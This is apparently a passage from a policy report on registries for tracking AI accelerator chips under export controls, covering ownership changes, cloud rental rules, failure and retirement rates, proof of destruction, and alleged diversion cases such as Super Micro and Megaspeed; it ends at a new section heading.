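This invented example shows how these events combine. In January 2027 Alder Cloud, a Texas company, buys a 72-chip rack from a server maker in Taiwan. In February it transfers the rack to Alder Finance I, a special-purpose company that borrows most of the price. In March the rack moves to Johor Hosting's data centre in Malaysia, and in April Rio Software, a Brazilian firm, rents all of it through Alder's cloud service. In 2030 Alder Finance I sells the rack to Siam Compute, a Thai company, which moves it to Bangkok and uses it for its own work.

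Before the first sale, each of the 72 entries lists the server maker as owner and holder, Taiwan as the location, and no user. The table shows the effect of missing one report when all the earlier steps have been reported.

| Step | Entry with a report | Entry without this report | Wrong fields across 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Owner: Alder Cloud. Holder: server maker. User: none. Location: Taiwan | Owner: server maker. Holder: server maker. User: none. Location: Taiwan | 72 |
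| Financing | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: server maker. User: none. Location: Taiwan | Owner: Alder Cloud. Holder: server maker. User: none. Location: Taiwan | 72 |
| Housing | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: Johor Hosting. User: none. Location: Johor | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: server maker. User: none. Location: Taiwan | 144 |
| Rental | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: Johor Hosting. User: Rio Software. Location: Johor | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: Johor Hosting. User: none. Location: Johor | 72 |
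| Resale | Owner, holder and user: Siam Compute. Location: Bangkok | Owner: Alder Finance I. Holder: Johor Hosting. User: Rio Software. Location: Johor | 288 |

If nobody reported any of the five steps, the registry would end with 288 wrong fields, the same number as if only the resale report were missing. But the earlier reports would let an inspector go to Johor Hosting and ask who collected the rack, instead of having to start in Taiwan and reconstruct three years of contracts.

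A single accurate report in 2030 would correct all 288 fields, but the history would still omit whoever held the chips between the server maker and Siam Compute. A registry can therefore have correct current entries and still be of little use for tracing a chip. It should keep old values with their dates and mark any gap between one holder and the next.

The US rule would require filings for only some of these events. Because Alder Cloud is American, the delivery to Johor would need no licence, but the exporter would have to include it in a monthly report. The sale to Siam Compute would need a licence, since Thailand is one of the five countries and the buyer isn't American. The transfer to Alder Finance I and Rio Software's rental would require no filing.

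### When only the user changes

Suppose Rio Software's contract ends in 2028 and a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents the rack instead. Alder Finance I still owns the rack, which is still in Johor Hosting's building. No customs officer sees the change, and a location check gives the same result as before.

For years, US rules did not cover changes of this kind. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

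The November 2026 rule now requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of a chip's maximum computing power. The Vanguard USA reports that this is about 750 H100s. Under certain conditions, the rule excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

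The rule also applies to chips that a data centre has already installed. If the data centre later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, the change counts as a transfer, and whoever makes it, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence. This applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already supplying such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

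The threshold applies to the total that a data centre supplies, so the entry for one rack can't show whether anyone has crossed it. If each chip in Alder's rack counted as four H100s, the rack would be equivalent to 288 H100s and the rental to the Chinese subsidiary would need no licence. Three such racks would be equivalent to 864, which is above the threshold. They could be in three different buildings and still count together, because the rule combines "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them operate as one. To check the total with a registry, BIS would have to find every user with the same ultimate parent and add up their chips across linked sites.

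The cloud provider normally learns of a new customer first, but it may not know whom the customer is working for. The rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The user field could then correctly name a firm in Singapore but omit the Chinese company BIS is concerned about. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use. These checks could supply much of the data for a registry's user field, although they depend on what customers tell the provider.

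BIS also claims that an older rule already covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, the agency now says that a restriction on exports "for an entity" in China always included cases where that entity remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review point out that the October 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing power as a service. If BIS's reading prevails, companies may have to establish who was using their chips years ago, which they can't do from a registry that overwrites the old user's name with each change.

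The 50 per cent test is a practical way to limit the work, since a registry would need to name a cluster's main user only when one customer takes more than half of it. The test would miss a Chinese customer with 40 per cent of a very large cluster, even though that share could be far more than 750 H100s. Providers should therefore also report any customer above the legal threshold.

### Chain of custody

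A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who was responsible for an item at each moment. Police keep one for evidence, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes one for AI chips, starting at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a version in which the last recorded holder is responsible if someone diverts a chip.

This rule gives companies a reason to report. Johor Hosting would otherwise have little to gain from telling anyone that Siam Compute has collected the rack, but under the rule it remains responsible for the 72 chips until it files the report. An authority also knows whom to question without first having to work out what happened to the rack.

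The same rule gives the seller a reason to pass the chips to anyone who will accept them on paper. If Siam Compute were a shell company that closed a month later, the record would be complete but the last holder would no longer exist. A registry can reduce this risk by accepting only buyers whose identity it has checked. It can also treat the sale as pending, and the seller as responsible, until the buyer confirms the serial numbers. Neither measure stops a real company from accepting chips and then going bankrupt.

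Responsibility is also unclear when several companies share control. Johor Hosting holds the rack but has no right to sell it. Alder Finance I can sell it but may never have sent anyone to see it, and Alder Cloud decides who uses it. If the rack disappears, each can blame another. It would be better to make the owner responsible for reporting sales and loans, the holder for moves, and the cloud provider for changes of user. A chain that recorded only possession would miss changes of user, because a remote customer never holds the chip.

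The new US rule contains a weak form of the same idea. Anyone who supplies covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need permission, according to National Law Review. If each seller does this, every later owner should receive the warning. But the notice goes to the recipient, so BIS does not learn from it who the recipient is.

The number of chips also makes transfers hard to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that factories make millions of these chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. It concludes that the system would have to be automated. The links between chips and racks described earlier would help, because the seller of a 72-chip rack could file one report for the whole rack and the buyer could confirm it once.

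Seizures and insolvencies need a separate procedure, because a borrower whose chips have been seized may refuse to confirm the transfer, and a dissolved company is unable to confirm it. The registry should let a lender or administrator report the change alone, with a court order or the loan contract as proof, and then notify the previous holder, who can then object.

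## Failure, repair, loss and scrapping

Chips also leave their recorded locations because they break, as the Johor module did in September 2026, or because they become obsolete or go missing.

### From fault to removal

When an accelerator fails, the operator usually takes the whole machine offline. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair process in Google's data centres. Stress tests run for many hours, and a diagnostic program then picks the part most likely to be faulty from more than 100 replaceable parts. Often the technician only has to take the part out and plug it back in. If the machine fails the tests again, the technician may swap the part for a spare, and the cycle continues until the machine passes or an expert takes over. Google's replaceable parts include both single accelerators and the trays that carry them. Swapping a full tray in an H100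 machine could change eight registry entries at once.

Operators differ in how long they keep trying to fix a machine. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the staff of one fleet with thousands of GPUs may reboot a faulty machine, switch its power off and on, or hand it to the vendor. A repaired machine must pass a test of at least two hours. In *Guard* (2026), engineers replaced any machine that needed attention three times within a week.

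These methods remove some chips that still work. When several GPUs in one machine stopped responding, Google's program recommended repairing the connections to them in 76.3 per cent of cases and the GPUs in only 8.5 per cent. These were recommendations, not confirmed faults, but they suggest that a technician who swapped every unresponsive GPU would remove many working ones. Wen and colleagues also mention that technicians' actions are sometimes recorded incorrectly, so a registry that took its data from repair tickets would repeat those mistakes.

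Some damage is permanent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) explains that recent Nvidia GPUs have spare rows of memory and substitute one when a row goes bad. The substitution fails once the spares in a bank of memory run out. Engineers at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replace GPUs that repeatedly report this failure.

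An operator may send a failed chip back to the manufacturer in exchange for another. The manufacturer can repair the chip and return it, refurbish it for a different customer, use it for parts or scrap it. A registry should keep the chip's entry open throughout this process, because if it closes the entry too early, it loses track of a chip that may work again.

| Event | Entry of the removed chip | Entry of the replacement |
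|---|---|---|
| Restart, reset or reseating | No change | None |
| Swap for a spare | Stays open as "removed, awaiting diagnosis" | Already open, now "in service" |
| Return to the manufacturer | Stays open with the manufacturer as holder, and as owner if it keeps the chip | Already open, with the customer as new owner and holder |
| Repair or refurbishment | Stays open, with a new owner or holder when the chip leaves | None |
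| Transfer of the die to another board | Closes, with a link to the new entry | Opens under the new board's serial number |
| Use for parts | Stays open until someone destroys the die | None |
| Destruction | Closes after verification | None |

A registry should create a replacement chip's entry at the factory, because otherwise every spare in storage would be unregistered. Even one cluster can have many spares. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a training cluster of 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200s each. Three of the servers were spares, so 24 of the cluster's 504 GPUs were held as replacements.

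### How often chips fail

The CNAS working paper of 2023 gave two estimates of the share of data-centre GPUs that fail each year, about 28 per cent and about 5 per cent. The higher one came from a 2020 study by George Ostrouchov and colleagues of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the mean time between hardware failures was about three years per GPU. If chips fail at a constant rate, then

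annual failure rate = 1 − e^(−1/M)

where M is the mean time between failures in years. For M = 3 the result is 28 per cent.

Fist and Grunewald had no field data for the A100, so they started from Nvidia's specification of 108 years between failures, or an annual failure rate of 0.92 per cent. Titan's GPUs had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. Dividing 108 years by five gives an annual rate of 4.5 per cent, which is the source of the "about 5 per cent". The estimate assumes that the A100, a much newer chip, would also fail about five times as often as specified.

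Later work on the Titan records suggests that 28 per cent a year is too high an average. The cleaned data in *SSH-Net* (2026) cover 19,319 GPUs, of which 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the host processor and 3,093 through memory errors. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies both as failures that could lead to replacement. The GPUs that failed in these two ways make up 22 per cent of the total, although Titan ran for nearly seven years, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). At 28 per cent a year, more than half the GPUs would have failed within three years. The figures may differ because Titan's GPUs were not all alike. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only an older batch, to avoid large biases.

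The Titan records are also a good model for a registry. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) explains that researchers worked out each GPU's lifespan from the serial numbers and locations recorded in repeated inventory scans and failure logs between 2012 and 2019.

Newer measurements are hard to compare because they count different events. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2018, and ran it for a year. The table converts their counts, along with those from Lablup and Titan, to the same unit.

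| Cluster | Event | Events a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 504 GPUs, 55 days | Any recorded failure | 22 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruption of training | 10, if each server has eight GPUs |
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs, nearly seven years | First serious failure of a GPU | 4 to 7, depending on how long the average GPU served |
| Second-hand V100s, 128 GPUs, one year | Replacement of a GPU | 0.8 |

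Only the V100 figure counts chips that technicians replaced. It is also the least certain, because one failure among 128 GPUs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent. Cao and colleagues had tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones. Their annual failure rate of 6.25 per cent also includes the failures of five ordinary processors and two network cards.

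The number of interruptions is a poor guide to how many chips are removed. At Meta, faults in the GPUs' own memory, circuits and cooling caused just under a third of the interruptions, or about 3 a year per 100 GPUs. A single faulty machine can also cause repeated interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 to seven servers. In ten of the 17 failures Lablup recorded, the GPU driver logged an error code for which the standard response is a restart, a reset or a reboot. Even a serious failure may not lead to a chip's removal. On Delta, one error put a machine out of service for 23 hours, and a reboot fixed it.

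There is also no fixed ratio for converting interruptions into removals. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which restarting resolved 73 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) gives IBM's hardware failure rate as 2 to 5 per cent a month, which is higher than any rate in the table. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, but the rate is for hardware in general.

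Operators could tell registries how often they swap hardware. Meta tracks this separately from how often training fails, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Until companies publish such figures for recent chips, 5 per cent a year is a reasonable planning assumption, though it may be too low for newer models. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with less memory.

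### One year in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips in service, removes 5 per cent of them a year and fails to report one removal in five.

100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 removals

5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000 unreported removals

Each unreported removal leaves a ghost entry, so the registry gains 1,000 ghost entries a year. That is 1 per cent of the fleet, the same share as the 10,000 smuggled chips in a million that CNAS wanted inspectors to detect. This number is proportional to the removal rate, so it would be 184 a year at Nvidia's specified 0.92 per cent and 5,600 at 28 per cent.

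The operator also installs 5,000 replacements. If he reports all of them, the registry shows 101,000 chips at a site that has 100,000, and someone may notice the difference. If he leaves out 1,000 replacements to match the 1,000 removals he didn't report, the total stays at 100,000. The registry then has 1,000 entries for chips that have left, and the site has 1,000 chips that the registry lists somewhere else or not at all.

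### Retirement

Many chips leave service while they still work. Cao and colleagues put the typical deployment of a data-centre GPU at about three years, in line with its warranty. Other chips stay in service much longer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who say that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

Service life affects a registry more than the failure rate does. An operator that keeps the fleet at 100,000 chips and replaces each chip after three years retires about 33,000 a year, more than six times the 5,000 that fail. With an eight-year service life, the operator retires 12,500 a year. A growing fleet retires a smaller share because most of its chips are new.

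Company accounts are a weak guide to when a chip will go out of service. A depreciation schedule spreads a chip's cost over the years its owner expects to use it, so a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of stretching these schedules, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Ma, Alpine Macro considered such fears overstated, partly because newer software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at first. A chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero, so the registry should mark it as retired only when the operator takes it out of service, and should keep the entry open even then.

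Many retired chips go to new users. A V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in bulk by March 2026, and the price of a 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. Cao and colleagues bought their V100s, processors and circuit boards second-hand and used them to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. They also note that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If operators kept those for three years, many reached the second-hand market in 2026. Alpine Macro expects black-market demand from China to continue, so some old chips will probably have buyers who don't want the sale reported.

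### Theft and loss in transit

The failure rates above cover only hardware faults, not theft and loss, which tend to affect many chips at once. The theft of one lorry carrying ten 72-chip racks would make 720 registry entries wrong.

Repairs increase the number of chips being shipped. If the operator in the example returns all 5,000 removed chips and receives 5,000 replacements, 10,000 chips travel each year. If one in 1,000 went missing on the way, a rate chosen only for illustration, the registry would have ten missing chips to record, far fewer than the 1,000 unreported removals. As with a sale, the sender should remain responsible until the recipient confirms each chip's serial number.

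A stolen chip probably still works, so the registry should mark it as missing and not close its entry just because it was stolen. The owner should supply the police report, the carrier's records and any insurance claim. A police report doesn't prove that a theft took place, but filing a false one exposes the owner to prosecution. An insurer that pays for the chip may become its legal owner, in which case the registry should update the owner field. Manufacturers could also check every chip they receive for repair against the list of missing chips.

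### Proof of destruction

A false report of destruction does more harm than an unreported removal, because it leads the registry to close the chip's entry. The chip still works but is no longer registered, so checks on a sample of entries can't cover it. Owners also have a reason to lie, since a second-hand H100 costs about $18,500, according to Cao and colleagues, but is worth very little as scrap. Even an honest owner may be wrong, because a chip that failed in one server might work in another or after a repair.

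A registry could accept three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycler's certificate | A named company accepts responsibility for destroying the listed chips | The recycler may never have checked the chips against the list | Old chips of little value |
| Returned part | The manufacturer has received the chip and identified it | The chip may still work | Failures under warranty |
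| Witnessed destruction | An independent inspector identified the chip and saw its destruction | Staff time and travel | Large batches of recent chips |

Certificates of destruction are cheap, but a recycler can fill one in by copying serial numbers from the customer's inventory without opening a crate. Even if the recycler reads every label, someone may already have moved a chip from its labelled board to another. A registry that accepts certificates should therefore license recyclers, require photographs of the dies and make surprise visits before shredding.

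Returning the part works well under warranty because the manufacturer wants to be sure it isn't exchanging a new accelerator for an empty board. If the chip still runs, the manufacturer can check its device key. A dead chip can't sign anything, so the manufacturer must rely on the ECID, if it is still readable, or the markings on the package. The registry entry stays open in the manufacturer's name until the manufacturer destroys the chip. Returns cover fewer retired chips, since many leave service at about the time their warranties end.

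Witnessed destruction gives the best evidence, provided the inspector identifies each chip first and the machine breaks up the die. If the machine crushes only the circuit board, someone could mount the surviving die on another board. CNAS estimated that an ordinary chip inspection would take under ten minutes and cost about $50 in staff time. At that rate, witnessing the destruction of 5,000 chips would cost $250,000 before travel. The $50 is less than 0.3 per cent of the price of a second-hand H100 but almost the whole price of a V100. To save time, recyclers could collect chips into large batches, and the inspector could check a random sample from each before watching the whole batch being shredded.

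## Diversion and false records

A registry gains 10,000 ghost entries whether a careless operator scraps 10,000 chips without reporting it or a smuggler sends that many to China. The smuggler's entries are harder to find because he needs them to look right.

### How falsification differs from neglect

Suppose a registry lists 2,000 chips at each of 500 companies, but 10,000 of the million listed chips aren't there. If carelessness is the only cause, each company is missing about 20 chips, and a full count at almost any company would reveal the problem. If smuggling is the only cause, five companies could account for all 10,000 missing chips while the other 495 have perfect records. The error rate is 1 per cent in both cases, but in the smuggling case 99 in 100 visits to randomly chosen companies would find nothing wrong.

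The entries themselves also differ, as in this invented comparison of two chips that have both left their recorded sites.

| Field | Neglected entry | Falsified entry |
|---|---|---|
| User | Blank | The company that bought the chip |
| Location | A site the chip left last year | A warehouse with a signed lease |
| Last verified | 14 months ago | Last month |
| Supporting documents | None | Purchase order, lease and audit report |
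| Actual location | A scrap dealer's yard | A data centre in China |

If inspectors started with the registry's oldest and least complete entries, they would reach smugglers last, because smugglers would keep their false records complete and up to date. Complete records aren't suspicious, since most honest companies have them too. The authority therefore needs evidence that the chips' holder can't create, such as a power company's record of how much electricity the site uses.

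### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with it over servers that allegedly went to China without a licence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but the company confirmed the connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

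Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, directed executives of a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department specifies at least $510 million as diverted, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often mistakenly give the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

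In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff audited a warehouse rented by Company-1. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had set out non-working replicas in their place. They used thousands of replicas during the scheme and had some of the August ones ready again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during that visit, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say what the inspectors concluded.

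An inspector who counts labelled servers in a warehouse learns that the right number of objects of the right shape are there, but not whether they contain GPUs or whether the number on a label matches the one stored in the hardware. The inspector would have learned both by choosing a few servers at random, having them switched on and checking their device keys, because the H100s, H200s and B200s in the indictment are all recent enough to have such keys. If a warehouse doesn't have enough power to run an AI server, the inspector could take the chosen ones to a site that does.

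A visit to the warehouse also couldn't show whether Company-1 had anywhere to use the servers. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false leases to suggest it had enough data-centre space, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity it would have needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating.

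Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that start-ups can use servers as security to raise money for data-centre space. This explanation is reasonable for the first few months, but becomes less convincing as the purchases grow and expensive servers stay in boxes. A registry's operator could therefore ask anyone storing a large number of servers when and where they will be installed.

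Earlier reviews inside Super Micro had not stopped the sales. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2024 board review that examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion, although the dates in the court records indicate that the scheme was already running. A second board-led investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company still took action against several employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some of them.

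The table gives the position of each defendant in early December 2026.

| Defendant | Role | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president until March 2026 | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang | Manager in the Taiwan office | The same three | Last reported to be a fugitive in October |
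| Sun | Contractor and broker | The same three, plus conspiracy to obstruct justice | Pleaded guilty to all four in October; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |

The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud charges carry up to five years each. A judge postponed Liaw's trial after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

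Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The facts about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, are much less settled. GZERO Media reports that it joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, which gave it priority access to new hardware. US authorities began investigating it in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.

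In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, and that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025). He also claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren. She called the claim a lie at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, because some of the chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

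At the same hearing, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said this happened far down the supply chain, among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed, he said, after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

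A complete count is hard to reconcile with blocked inspections. Nvidia may have counted the chips at a different time or relied partly on Megaspeed's records. Even a complete physical count would prove only where the chips were on the day of the count.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. But on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive US exports. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that, according to an official, all six had some link to Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not say that diversion took place.

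As of early December, nobody has proved in court that chips sold to Megaspeed reached China. If they did, nobody has shown whether Megaspeed or a later buyer sent them, or whether anyone at Nvidia knew. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues.

In a registry, "disputed" would be a more accurate status for these chips than "diverted", which would treat an allegation as a fact, or "in service, verified by Nvidia", which would hide the dispute from the next official to read the entry. The registry should also record each blocked inspection with its date and leave the "last verified" field unchanged, so that a holder can't make an entry look current by turning inspectors away.

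### Taiwan's indictments of August 2026

Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August 2026 with smuggling 74 AI servers, worth roughly $40 million, into China. GZERO Media cites a New York Times report that the alleged operation used forklifts and shipping containers. Servers of this kind can weigh several thousand pounds. If the allegations are true, the case counts against Huang's argument about size, because smugglers can move such servers with ordinary warehouse freight equipment.

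Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan indicted nine people over B300s, a more recent Nvidia chip, soon after Super Micro finished its internal investigation that month. This may be the same case. Gerut reports that Taiwanese investigators had also detained four Super Micro employees in July to question them about sales to a technology company.

If each of the 74 servers contained eight GPUs, the shipment held 592 chips. That would be 37 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for H100s kept in one place outside monitored facilities.

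### Inspectors who gain from the sale

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. A salesperson who reports missing servers may lose the customer and the next commission. On sales of $510 million, a 0.1 per cent commission would be $510,000.

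Some defendants allegedly interfered with audits and inspections. According to NonPro Archive's summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds removed, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. In a separate case, prosecutors charged an executive with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

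A company's top executives can also have conflicts of interest. Huang has acknowledged a relationship from late 2024 until early 2026 with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He did not report it to Nvidia's board. He testified that he never gave her confidential information, and the relationship may not have affected any inspection. But a regulator could hardly treat Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips as independent evidence.

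Salespeople have some advantages as inspectors because they know the customer, know what the equipment should look like, and are already in the country. A registry could accept their visits as a first check if each entry records who verified it and who employs that person. An official could then see at once that, say, only the seller had ever inspected a company's 4,000 chips. For large buyers, someone with no stake in the sale should repeat the check, and sales managers should not be able to lift a hold.

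Even an independent inspector needs a test that a replica would fail. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly prepared the same replicas for the Commerce Department's officers, who had nothing to gain from the sale, as for the company's own staff.

### Detected and total diversion

Bloomberg found, according to Engadget, that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. US officials told Bloomberg they believed smugglers had already brought at least that many into China. This figure is the capacity of planned buildings, and nobody has counted the chips. It could be too high if operators never fill the buildings or fill them with Chinese chips, or too low because it leaves out buyers elsewhere. GZERO Media notes, for example, that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes acquiring restricted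 chips as recently as November 2026.

Analysts can also compare a region's chip imports with what its data centres could use. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never received a clear answer about how South-East Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. The difference between imports and capacity gives an upper limit on diversion, since it includes chips that honest companies have bought early and put in storage. The comparison also requires good import figures, which Malaysia's government, for one, says it doesn't have.

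The estimate mentioned earlier, of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, is about four times the officials' minimum. The top of CNAS's range for 2024 alone is also well above that minimum.

Nvidia has given a much smaller figure, saying that the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent. If that is a share of sales, whether it is accurate depends heavily on how one counts the Super Micro case. The sales in question would have to exceed $500 billion if all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases are included, but only $102 billion if the count is limited to the $510 million that prosecutors specify.

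The main public cases can be compared with the estimates of total diversion.

| Case | Value of chips or servers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million specified as diverted | One guilty plea, one trial pending, one fugitive |
| Servers allegedly smuggled by a man arrested in California in 2026 | $300 million | Charged |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | $160.8 million bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
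| New Jersey warehouses | More than $30 million, seized | Two people arrested in late 2025 |
| Taiwan's 74 servers | About $40 million | Charged |

The larger figures add up to about $3 billion. The servers in the Taiwanese case were valued at about $540,000 each, or $68,000 a chip with eight chips per server. At that value, $3 billion would be roughly 45,000 chips. Prosecutors say $900 million of this was diverted or reached China, which would be about 13,000 chips. These chip counts are probably somewhat low, because older chips cost less than B300s. Based on them, the court cases would cover between 12 and 39 per cent of the officials' 115,000 chips, and between 3 and 10 per cent of the 450,000.

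The gap is expected, because a chip appears in a court case only after investigators have found the scheme, gathered evidence and decided to prosecute. The Justice Department has brought only about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. Company-1 began buying servers in 2024, but the charges came in March 2026, so schemes that began this year may not reach a court until 2028. Investigators also can't search a data centre in China to find out where its chips came from.

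If court cases cover one in ten diverted chips, and the chips in those cases make up 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's sales, then 5 per cent of its sales are diverted. That share is an average over all its sales, most of which may carry little risk. It could be far higher among chips sold through small companies in South-East Asia.

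## How fast registries decay

Many errors in a chip registry would come from ordinary changes that nobody reported, but nobody has yet run such a registry long enough to count them. Older registries offer some evidence. Auditors have examined US registers of aircraft, firearms, radioactive sources and exported weapons, and the foundation that oversees an international list of company identifiers publishes statistics about it. The error rates vary widely, partly because each organisation counted something different.

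### Owners who stop reporting

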